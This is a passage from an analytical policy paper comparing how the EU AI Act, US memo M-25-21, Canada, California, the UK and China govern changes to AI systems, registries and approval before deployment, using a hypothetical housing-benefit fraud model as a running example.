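The FRIA has the weakest of these rules. Article 27(2) applies the duty to the first use of a system. After that, the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that one of the six required elements has changed or is no longer up to date. The deployer does not have to review the assessment at set intervals or suspend use while updating it. The article also does not expressly require the deployer to send the updated version to the regulator, which could therefore have only the original for years.

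M-25-21 has a better test, under which a modification is significant if it meaningfully alters the AI's impact so that earlier evaluations, training or documentation would mislead users, overseers or the people affected. An official can apply this by reading the old assessment and marking each sentence that is no longer true. The memo also requires monitoring designed to detect changes to the system, its data or its context. But agencies choose how often to reassess, and the only fixed interval is for waivers, which the chief AI officer must recertify every year.

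Canada gives its departments examples instead of a general test. A department must update its AIA if it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies the system to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. It doesn't need to for security patches, a move to cloud hosting, or retraining that leaves the system's capabilities and functioning largely unchanged. The exemption for retraining is risky, because a retrained fraud model can be just as capable overall but have its errors shifted from one group to another.

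In California, a business must complete the assessment before it starts the processing, review it at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change. A change is material if it creates a new negative impact, makes a known one larger or more likely, or weakens a safeguard. These rules do not bind a city office, but at its error rate, the housing model would produce about 170 wrongful flags in 45 days. Requiring an updated assessment before the change took effect would prevent those flags if the update revealed the problem, though it would also delay improvements.

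The California assessment must also weigh risks against benefits. An earlier draft of the regulations prohibited processing if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits to consumers, the business, other stakeholders and the public. The final text instead makes restricting or prohibiting such processing the "goal" of the assessment. The business must still record whether it will go ahead, but the regulations no longer explicitly prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits.

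### When a modified system needs a new conformity assessment

EU law is stricter about renewing the provider's conformity assessment than about renewing the FRIA. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

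Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through the case of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. If the retailer starts using the software to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify:

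- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through a settings page that the vendor provides.

The third change involves no new code or data, yet it could alter who gets a job more than the other two. The same is true of the cut-off for the housing model. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical device software already does, and the Commission is preparing guidelines on this. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, even a substantial modification does not require the provider to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

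Article 27 does not settle how a substantial modification affects the deployer's FRIA. The Act's preamble treats a substantially modified system as a new AI system, so the housing office's next use of the model would arguably be a "first use", and the office would have to carry out a new FRIA and notify the regulator again. That duty would be much firmer than one that depends on what the office "considers".

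### Changes assessed in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by including future changes in the first one. The most developed example is the predetermined change control plan, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews for medical devices. Congress gave the FDA express authority over these plans in December 2022. A manufacturer does not need to make a new submission for a change that follows an authorised plan, even if the change would otherwise have required one.

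FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. For software that estimates a patient's risk of dying after surgery, these might include retraining the model every year on recent patients while keeping the same inputs. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It might require the new version to identify at least 90% of high-risk patients, both overall and among those over 75. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination, and how the protocol controls the risks.

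If the retrained model identifies 93% of high-risk patients overall but only 86% of those over 75, it fails and the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If it passes, the manufacturer can release it without waiting for the FDA. Using the software on children would normally be outside the plan, however well it performed, because under the guidance, changes should stay within the device's intended use.

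The AI Act allows for similar plans. Its definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes, and Article 43(4) expressly excludes predetermined changes to systems that continue to learn after release, provided the changes are in the technical documentation. The housing model's vendor could plan to retrain it each January and release the new version only if it found at least 540 of the 1,200 frauds and kept the ratio of wrongful-flag rates between groups below 1.5.

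The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas providers of most Annex III systems carry out their own conformity assessments and so approve their own plans. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of the initial assessment. A vendor could be tempted to write "periodic model improvements" and treat every later version as planned. A plan deserves this exemption only if it states which test results would block a release.

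Even a good plan covers only one product. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor retrains its model under a plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification. The hospital would be best placed to notice, so its own assessment should list each system that feeds another and treat an update to the first as a reason to test the second.

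### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act exempts systems released before the Act's high-risk duties begin from those duties until their design changes significantly. For Annex III uses, the duties begin in December 2027. In the amended text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, the exemption applies to "operators", who include deployers, so it covers the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as well as the provider's duties. The Act's bans on certain practices apply to systems of any age.

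For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If the housing office started using its model in 2026 and the vendor did not change the design, neither would have to comply with the Annex III duties for the first 32 months after they begin. At the current rate, the model would flag about 3,700 honest claims in that time. The office would still need a DPIA under the GDPR. For a private bank with a credit-scoring system of the same age, the exemption would have no end date.

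The Act does not define a significant change in design. Its preamble treats the concept as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Whether a modification is substantial depends on what the provider planned for in its initial conformity assessment, but an older system may never have had one. Without one, the vendor and the regulator would have to reconstruct the system's December 2027 design, perhaps from old manuals and code.

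The exemption also gives vendors a reason not to fix their products. Removing the input that records how many families share an address would cut wrongful flags in the minority group from 560 to 300, but it might count as a significant design change and bring the model under the Act, while an unchanged model would stay exempt. Some relief is arguably fair, since reassessing every old system at once would overwhelm providers and regulators. California gave businesses until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before its rules took effect, whether or not they improve their systems.

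### When a supplier changes the model underneath

All these rules are hardest to apply when the change happens outside both the provider's and the deployer's organisations. Suppose the housing vendor rebuilds its product around a general-purpose language model, accessed over the internet, that summarises claimants' letters for the scoring software. The model's supplier then replaces it with a newer version under the same name without telling anyone.

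Like the revised version described earlier, the product had been finding 570 frauds a year and wrongly flagging 300 honest claims from the minority group and 840 from everyone else. The new language model misreads letters by people writing in their second language more often, and other letters less often. Wrongful flags rise to an annual rate of 450 for the minority group and fall to 690 for everyone else.

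| Annual figures | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds found | 570 | 570 |
| Wrongful flags, all claimants | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Wrongful-flag rate, minority group | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Wrongful-flag rate, everyone else | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Every overall figure is the same, so a manager who checks the totals would see nothing wrong. But the product now fails the office's limit of 1.5, and the office's assessment no longer describes it accurately.

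Schnurr considers a similar case, in which the vendor itself swaps the model and accuracy changes significantly. That swap may be a substantial modification, depending on whether the initial conformity assessment anticipated it or the exception for systems that continue to learn covers it. The definition does not specify who must make the change, so a swap by the supplier could count too. If the vendor planned for new language models and tested each one before use, it would not need a new conformity assessment. Here the vendor did not test the new model because it did not know about the swap.

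The office is in a similar position, because Article 27(2) requires it to revise its FRIA once it considers an element out of date, and it has no reason to think so yet. Under M-25-21, the update would be a significant modification because the old documentation is now misleading, and an agency's monitoring should be able to detect it. California's deadline runs from the date of the change, so a business could miss the deadline before learning of the change.

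Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and its model supplier, which helps to some extent. The article does not mention notice of new versions, but a provider probably could not comply with the Act without such notice. The contract should require notice before any change, or fix the exact version. Suppliers often offer dated versions that stay the same, but they usually retire them eventually, and the office then has to reassess on the supplier's timetable.

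Because notice can fail, the office also needs its own test. It could keep a fixed set of old claims, run the set through the product every week, and compare how often each group is flagged. The set has to be large. If the product finds the same share of fraud in both groups, it would flag about 10 of 200 claims from the minority group before the update and 14 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 claims, the numbers would be about 104 and 141, and the office would have good reason to suspend the product while it asked the vendor what had changed.

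## Registries as a condition of deployment

The housing office's weekly test can show that its assessment no longer describes the product, but nobody outside the office will learn of it. A public registry could make that information available to them. If a law forbade the office to use any system missing from the registry, the registry could also be used to stop the office from using the product.

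A registry needs three things to block deployment. It must identify each system precisely enough for an inspector or a computer program to match the entry to the running software. It must record the status and date of the system's assessment, since an entry without them shows only that the system exists. And a rule must forbid people to use unlisted systems. Vehicle registration in Britain has all three. The number plate identifies the car, the official record shows when its roadworthiness test expires, and anyone who drives an unregistered car on the road commits an offence.

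### Who registers in the EU, and what they enter

The AI Act creates one database for the whole EU. The amended *Article 49*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires the vendor of the housing model to register itself and its product before placing the product on the market. The housing office, as a public authority, must then register itself, select the product in the database and register its use before that use begins. A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must register too.

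Private deployers don't have to register their use of AI in the database unless they act on behalf of a public authority. A bank that scores loan applicants must write a FRIA and send the results to the regulator, but it enters nothing in the database, so its customers can't look the results up. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, register with a national authority rather than in the database. The database does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product.

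The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what each party must enter. Article 49 provides a shorter form for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

| Who registers | What the ordinary entry contains | What the police and migration entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, trade name, purpose, data and operating logic, market status, countries, any notified body's certificate, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Data and operating logic, certificate, declaration, instructions |
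| Provider of an exempted system | Contact details, trade name, purpose, the exemption condition it relies on, market status | The exemption condition |
| Public authority that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summary of the FRIA's findings, summary of any DPIA | Both summaries |

The ordinary entries will be public. The European Commission's *Article 71* also requires them to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a buyer's software could look a product up automatically. Only the Commission and certain national authorities will see the police and migration entries. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published description of a fraud detector at the border could help people evade it. But the shorter form for these entries also leaves out the summary of a police force's FRIA, even though the entry is restricted, so the few officials who can open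 it will have to get the findings elsewhere.

An entry identifies a product fairly well but may not identify the version in use. The provider must give a trade name and any further "unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable, but Annex VIII does not expressly require a version number. If a supplier replaced the language model inside the housing product and kept the same name, the entry could remain unchanged.

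The registry holds less information about the assessment. The only expiry-date field in Annex VIII is for certificates from notified bodies, which the housing vendor does not need. The vendor would upload its declaration of conformity, and a reader would have to open that file to find out how old it was. The office would enter a summary of its FRIA, with no field for the date. The annex does not specify what the summary should contain, so the office could report the rate of wrongful flags in each group, or it could write that it had identified a risk of unequal treatment and adopted safeguards. The vendor and the office must both keep their entries up to date, but this adds little for the office, because Article 27 lets it decide when its FRIA is out of date.

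### Whether anyone checks an entry

Neither Article 49 nor Article 71 requires anyone to approve an entry before it takes effect. The Commission runs the database and must offer technical and administrative support to the people who fill it in. A market surveillance authority may read an entry and open an investigation, but it is not required to do so before the system goes into use.

The European Commission has put online a prototype of its database of high-risk AI systems. The home page, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, is labelled "POC", for proof of concept, but also describes the site as the official database. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the prototype explains the procedure. A company first registers as a provider and proves its identity with documents that vary by country. It then fills in an online form for each system and attaches the declaration of conformity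 and the instructions for use. A biometric system also needs the notified body's certificate. The procedure confirms the company's identity but doesn't include a review of the system or the declaration.

The prototype's list, the European Commission's *High-risk AI systems*, has 23 entries, each with a number, such as HRAIS-237084, and a market status. The entries look like test data, so it would be unfair to judge the final database by them. A medical imaging product is listed under employment, and a system for managing a power grid is listed under essential services, although AI for managing electricity supply belongs in a national register. The list has no column for the status or date of an assessment, but the finished version may show more, because the Commission promises users a view of each system's "compliance status".

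A second list, the European Commission's *Deployments*, has 22 entries for public bodies, including a chatbot marked as recalled and a vehicle system marked as out of service. These also seem to be invented examples, and the providers may have changed the status after the deployers registered. Still, the examples suggest that an automatic warning to every registered deployer when a provider recalls its product would be useful, though the Act does not require one.

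### The ban on using unregistered systems

Under Article 26(8), a public authority must not use a high-risk system it had planned to use if it finds that the system is missing from the EU database, and it must inform the provider or distributor. The ban requires neither a regulator's decision nor proof of harm. The registration form reinforces the ban, because the housing office must enter the web address of the vendor's entry and cannot complete its own registration if the vendor has not registered.

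This rule can block deployment, but its scope is narrow. It binds only public authorities and EU institutions, so a supermarket chain that bought an unregistered recruitment tool would not break Article 26(8), though its vendor would be breaking Article 49. The ban also depends only on the vendor's entry. If the vendor had registered but the housing office had not written a FRIA on its own use of the model, the office would be in breach of Article 27, and of Article 49 if it had not registered that use. But Article 26(8), the strongest rule in the system, would not forbid the office to switch the model on.

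A provider can also avoid the ban by concluding that its product is exempt. The product is then not high-risk, and public authorities may use it without registering anything. But the ban is also too wide, presumably unintentionally. Read literally, it would stop a public water company from using a control system that the provider had correctly registered at national level, because the system would not be in the EU database.

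The exemption for older systems also covers registration and the ban, so until August 2030 neither will apply to a housing model from 2026 unless its design changes significantly.

### The dispute over when registration starts

Five days before the original start date of 2 August 2026, Henning (2026) reported in the Euractiv news article *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not open the database until the second half of 2027. He also noted that the Digital Omnibus had left unclear when registration would start.

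One reading is that the duty to register already applies. The Omnibus gave new dates to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 49 is in Section 5. Provisions with no special date apply from 2 August 2026. The official reasons for the delay, late standards and late national authorities, also seem poor reasons to delay registration, since a provider needs neither to enter its name and its product's purpose in a form. The preamble, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, says it is "crucial" for public accountability that even exempted systems be in the database.

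The other reading is that registration cannot start before the duties it depends on. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in Section 1, so until December 2027 no operative rule establishes which systems must register. Most of what an entry should contain does not exist yet either, because the declaration of conformity certifies compliance with requirements in Section 2, and Section 3 requires the FRIA.

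The amended Article 111(2), which exempts older high-risk systems, also supports the later date. It refers to "this Regulation", meaning the whole Act apart from its bans, so the exemption would cover Article 49. If "older" means launched before December 2027, as seems likely, a vendor that launches a recruitment tool in January 2027 has no registration duty in the meantime, whichever section Article 49 is in. This argument does not extend to systems exempted from the high-risk classification, because Article 111(2) concerns only high-risk systems. But a provider can't properly rely on an exemption from a classification that does not yet apply.

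The later date seems to be the better reading, mainly because of Article 111(2), and the Commission appears to agree. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its press release about the August deadline, describes the Omnibus as postponing "the rules on high-risk AI systems" to 2 December 2027 and makes no exception for registration. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act lists registration among the provider's high-risk duties and gives the same date for those duties. Neither mentions Article 49 by name, and the second is less reliable because another answer on the same page still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, which the Omnibus had changed. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have settled the point directly.

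For now the dispute has little practical effect, since a court would be unlikely to punish a company for failing to register in a database that had not opened. Cautious providers still lack a clear answer, and might at least draft their entries. The database's opening date will matter more when the ban in Article 26(8) begins on 2 December 2027. If the database opens that October, providers will have two months to register their systems before the ban. If it opens after the ban begins, the ban, read literally, would stop every public authority in the EU from starting to use a new high-risk system from Annex III, however well the provider had assessed it.

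### Exempted systems stay in the database

In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending the duty to register systems that providers had themselves judged not to be high-risk, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, reports that negotiators dropped this change. Parliament and Council kept the duty but deleted two fields from the form.

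On the original form, providers briefly summarized their grounds for the exemption and listed the EU countries where they had made the system available. They now state only which of the four conditions they rely on. The original form is in *Annex II*, a copy of the old text from the civil liberties group Statewatch.

Suppose a company sells software that sorts school applications. Its entry will state the software's purpose and that it performs a narrow procedural task. A parent who suspects that the software also ranks the children will find no reasoning there to check. A national authority can still request the provider's full written assessment, but without the list of countries it cannot tell from the database which exempted products are on sale in its territory. The change spares each provider perhaps a paragraph of writing. That benefit is small compared with the loss, because the exemption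 removes nearly every other duty and outsiders have few other ways to find out that a provider has used it.

Keeping these systems in the database was nonetheless the more important decision. If providers could exempt a product without registering it, nobody could tell whether a missing product had been exempted or its provider had ignored the law. Because exempted products must be registered too, a listed-use product that is missing from the database is suspicious in itself. Researchers will also be able to count how often providers rely on each condition, and ask questions if, say, half of all recruitment tools are registered as "preparatory".

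### Registries in other countries

Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and China all keep public lists of AI systems, but the lists have different purposes and cover different systems.

| Registry | What identifies the system | What it shows about assessment | Rule against unlisted use | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database, once it operates | Trade name and reference | Declaration of conformity; FRIA summary from public authorities | Yes, for public authorities | Stops public authorities; otherwise records |
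| Canada's published AIAs | Department and project | Full questionnaire and score | Department must publish before production | Stops a launch on paper; the department polices itself |
| US inventory | Agency and use case | For higher-risk uses, whether the agency has done one | No | Records only |
| UK transparency records | Organisation and tool | List of assessments | No | Records only |
| China's filing list | Service name and filing number | That the service passed a security assessment | Yes, for public generative AI services | Stops a launch |

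The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to publish the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) for an automated decision system before the system goes live, so Canada has no separate registration step. The directive does not cover systems in test environments. A department that publishes the AIA late has broken the directive from the first day of live use, and the Treasury Board can respond with any measure that Canada's law on public finances allows.

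Canadian readers also get more than the EU database will offer, since they can see every answer in the questionnaire. But nobody outside the department has to confirm that the AIA is online before the system starts. An outsider can notice a missing assessment only after learning from another source that the system exists.

In November 2025 the Canadian government reduced that problem by opening a register of more than 400 AI systems from 42 federal institutions. A union can now compare the register with the published AIAs and ask about the differences. Many of the listed systems will not need an AIA because they do not contribute to a decision about anyone, such as a tool that translates internal emails. Listing a system in the register is not a condition of using it.

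The US inventory predates M-25-21, which continues it. Federal agencies must list their uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to the White House budget office and publish most of it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to. When the budget office first published the combined list for 2024, it had more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies, which had marked 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

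An annual inventory cannot stop an agency from launching a system. An agency that submits its inventory in December and launches a new system in January can run it for most of a year before the entry is due. M-25-21 does not require an agency to discontinue a system just because its inventory entry is missing. The inventory is useful because it gives auditors and journalists a list to work from. For the higher-risk uses in the 2024 edition, agencies also had to report whether they had completed an impact assessment, so readers could see where they hadn't.

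The UK's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that central government departments have had to use since February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and tools such as chatbots that interact with the public directly. Each record describes the tool, its owner, its data and its risks, and has a field for the department's impact assessments. The duty comes from government policy rather than statute, and no rule forbids a department from using a tool without a record.

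Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025, nearly a year after they became compulsory. A list that short is of little use for finding unassessed systems, because if most tools in use are missing from it, a particular tool's absence is almost no evidence that it wasn't assessed. A registry therefore needs to be nearly complete before anyone can use it to enforce another duty. This is a practical argument for a ban like Article 26(8), which gives buyers a reason to make their suppliers register.

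### China's filing system

China's system can stop a launch because officials examine a service before they add it to the list. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this condition broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

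Practice is stricter than the text of the law. For filing, the Interim Measures refer to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which give providers ten working days after launch to file. For generative AI, however, companies normally submit their assessment to the regulator's provincial office and wait for the result before opening the service to the public. The provincial office can test the model itself before passing the application to the national office. After completing the filing, companies must display the model's name and filing number so users can check them against the published list. A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model can use a lighter provincial registration.

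The assessment has numerical pass marks. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse everything. Providers must inspect a sample of 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A national standard with the same purpose took effect in November 2025.

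By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, and a year later the total was more than 700. The process therefore does not keep most determined companies out, though these figures exclude applications that companies withdrew or changed after officials objected.

Unlike the other registries, the Chinese filing works as a gate to deployment, but it protects against different harms. The standard mainly covers what a model generates, including political content that the state prohibits and discriminatory or commercially unlawful material. One filing covers the service for all its users, and nobody has to examine what happens when a particular school or benefits office relies on it. The housing-benefit model would not need a filing, because it produces scores for investigators and generates nothing for the public.

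The Chinese list also mainly records the decisions of officials, who block a service by declining to accept its assessment. If the EU banned private deployers from using unlisted systems, a vendor with a careless assessment could still comply by filling in the form.

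## Approval by officials, assessors and regulators before use

A Chinese chatbot normally cannot be released to the public until officials have accepted its security assessment. Few other governments give a regulator that much power over a launch. In the United States and Canada, and under most of the EU's system, whoever approves an AI system works for the organisation that wants to use or sell it. Where outsiders take part, the procedures differ on what happens if they never reply.

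| Procedure | Who approves | On what evidence | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency, high-impact AI | An agency official, by signature | Impact assessment with a colleague's comments | Use may not start |
| EU, most Annex III systems | The provider | Its own documentation | No outside answer needed |
| EU, some biometric systems | A notified body | The provider's documentation and quality system | No launch |
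| EU, trial of an unreleased system | Market surveillance authority | Test plan | Approved after 30 days, unless national law rules this out |
| EU, FRIA | Nobody outside the deployer | Completed template | Use may start |
| EU, DPIA with high residual risk | Nobody, but the data protection authority advises and can ban | DPIA | Neither approved nor refused |
| Canada, level II and above | The department, and ministers at the top level | AIA and peer review | No launch |

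### The gate inside US agencies

M-25-21 is the most complete gate that a government has built for its own use of AI. It covers federal agencies apart from the intelligence services, and leaves out national security systems. For each high-impact use, Vought requires an agency to follow seven minimum practices:

1. test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
2. complete an impact assessment before deployment;
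3. monitor the system for poor performance and harm;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. offer users and the public a way to send feedback, where appropriate.

An agency must safely discontinue any use that does not comply with all seven practices. A federal benefits office with an excellent impact assessment but no appeals process would normally have to switch off its fraud model. The last five practices apply for as long as the system runs, so an agency that complies at launch can still fall out of compliance later.

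Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. In the meantime, some ran high-impact systems without following them. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, although it had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts.

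The memorandum tells agency heads to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk, and encourages them to choose officials who are responsible for the programme's results. These officials know the work and can decide quickly, but they also need the system to succeed. In the housing office, the head of the benefits service, who has a target for recovering money lost to fraud, would probably sign.

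An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks in its setting and find in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The first ground is easy to justify. If an agency uses AI to spot people in distress at sea, people could die if it is switched off during a review. The second depends on what the officer considers critical. Chief AI officers cannot delegate the decision, but they are hardly neutral, because the memorandum also gives them the job of promoting AI in their agencies.

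Publication is the main check on waivers. The White House budget office (OMB)'s *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report a waiver within 30 days of granting or revoking it. It also required them to publish a summary of each active waiver, with its justification, by 3 April 2026. If a use is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each. This duty applies even to the Defense Department, which is exempt from the inventory of AI uses. Some agencies have added their own limits. The National Archives will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

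The memorandum's rules on high-impact AI contain no procedure for extending the deadline. An agency that needed more time in April 2026 could stop using the system, waive the missing practices, run the system as a limited pilot, or reclassify it as not high-impact.

### What agencies did when the deadline came

Agencies used all four routes, but rarely used waivers. FedScoop's April 2026 survey of 28 agencies, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, gives the clearest account. The Department of Labor told reporters that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, but did not name any. The Department of Veterans Affairs answered all nine compliance questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It returned four others to development or retired them.

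The approval requirement worked less well at other agencies. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that monitoring was still in progress. The State Department listed no appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. Under the memorandum, all these systems should have been off unless the agency had a waiver or could show that the missing practice did not apply.

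The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory as not high-impact. This may well have been right, since an office assistant is seldom used to make decisions about people. The department also had one of the few waivers FedScoop found, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The tool did not need a waiver, because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

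The scarcity of waivers could mean that agencies mostly complied or that the other routes were easier. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to the budget office, a public summary and yearly renewal. An agency that reclassifies a system must also write down its reasons and publish a summary, but only once, and the seven practices then no longer apply to that system.

The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, published its update in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had by then filled in most of the missing answers. It had also made several changes that took systems out of the gate's reach:

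- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers to not high-impact. It gave no justification in the inventory and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed.
- ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, although the department says the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".
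- ICE retired a tool that had scored noncitizens from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, and another that screened job applicants' résumés.

The licence-plate case shows a weakness in the reporting form. OMB asks agencies the nine compliance questions only about fully deployed high-impact uses, so an agency that relabels a use as a pilot no longer has to answer them. The inventory does not show whether the plate reader meets the conditions for a pilot.

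The retirements may show that the approval requirement is working, but FedScoop found no stated reason for them. At the same time, the Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool that detected people in distress in the water. If it was retired because of a missing document, the requirement may have taken a useful tool out of service.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked what had been happening between April and July with uses for which the department had listed no safeguards. Under M-25-21, those uses should have stopped. The budget office receives reports and can ask for more, but the memorandum does not provide for it to stop a use itself. It also creates no rights for the public, so a traveller could not sue to enforce it.

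### A narrower gate for hiring

M-25-21 is still in force, and hiring is one of the areas in which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, advised agencies to apply M-25-21 to fewer hiring tools. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM concluded that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer and analysing hiring figures is generally not high-impact.

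The personnel office reasons that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is not the principal basis for the decision. Adam Starr, the office's chief information officer, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

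Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how they treat applicant evaluation. A tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably have a large influence on who gets the job, yet agencies may now use it without testing or an impact assessment. This objection seems right. If the tool recommends 20 of 400 applicants and an official reviews only those 20, the tool has in effect rejected the other 380, and the official's review, however careful, does not justify rejecting them. The personnel office itself reminded agencies that labelling a tool high-impact does not prohibit its use, which weakens the case for avoiding the label.

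### Conformity assessment in the EU

The AI Act's main check comes earlier, before the provider puts a system on the market. From December 2027, the housing vendor may not sell its model in the EU until it has completed a conformity assessment. Under *Article 43*, as published online by the European Commission, providers of systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III carry out the assessment themselves, through a procedure called internal control.

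Under the *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the vendor first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the model meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and accuracy. Finally, it checks that it designed and developed the model as the documentation describes.

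If the vendor is satisfied that its system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. By signing, the vendor takes legal responsibility for compliance, and it must keep the declaration for ten years. For software, the mark can be digital. If a notified body (an outside assessor) took part, its identification number follows the mark under Article 48 of the EU AI Act. If there is no number, the housing office knows that no outside assessor has examined the model.

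Biometrics is the only area in Annex III where a provider may need an outside assessor. A provider of facial recognition, for example, may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications issued by the Commission in their place. Otherwise, a notified body must examine both the documentation and the quality system. The only harmonised standard so far covers quality management. If the others are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has issued no specifications, every provider of high-risk biometric AI will need an outside assessment. This requirement is partly a substitute for missing standards, and it will restrict deployment less as the standards improve.

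When a notified body carries out the assessment, the provider cannot put the system on the market until that body approves it. The provider can choose any notified body, so it may be tempted to look for a lenient one. Notified bodies must tell each other when they refuse, suspend or withdraw approval of a quality system, so a second body should at least know about the first one's refusal. If the system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the provider has no choice, because the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years, and the provider needs a reassessment to extend them.

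AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Under the amended text, in the Future of Life Institute copy, a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component. If product law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can use this option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements.

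The Act also lets a market surveillance authority authorise a provider to release a system for a limited period before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within 15 days of being told, the authorisation counts as justified. In urgent cases, the police may start using a system before requesting authorisation. If the authority then refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and discard everything it produced.

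A provider needs more permission to test an unfinished system than to sell a finished one. Under Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, a vendor that wants to test the housing model on real claims before release, outside an official test environment, must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out tacit approval. The trial may last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more. Once the vendor has assessed its own model, however, it can sell it to every city in the country without approval. There is some logic to stricter control of trials, because nobody has yet assessed the system, but a sale may affect many more people than a trial, and for years.

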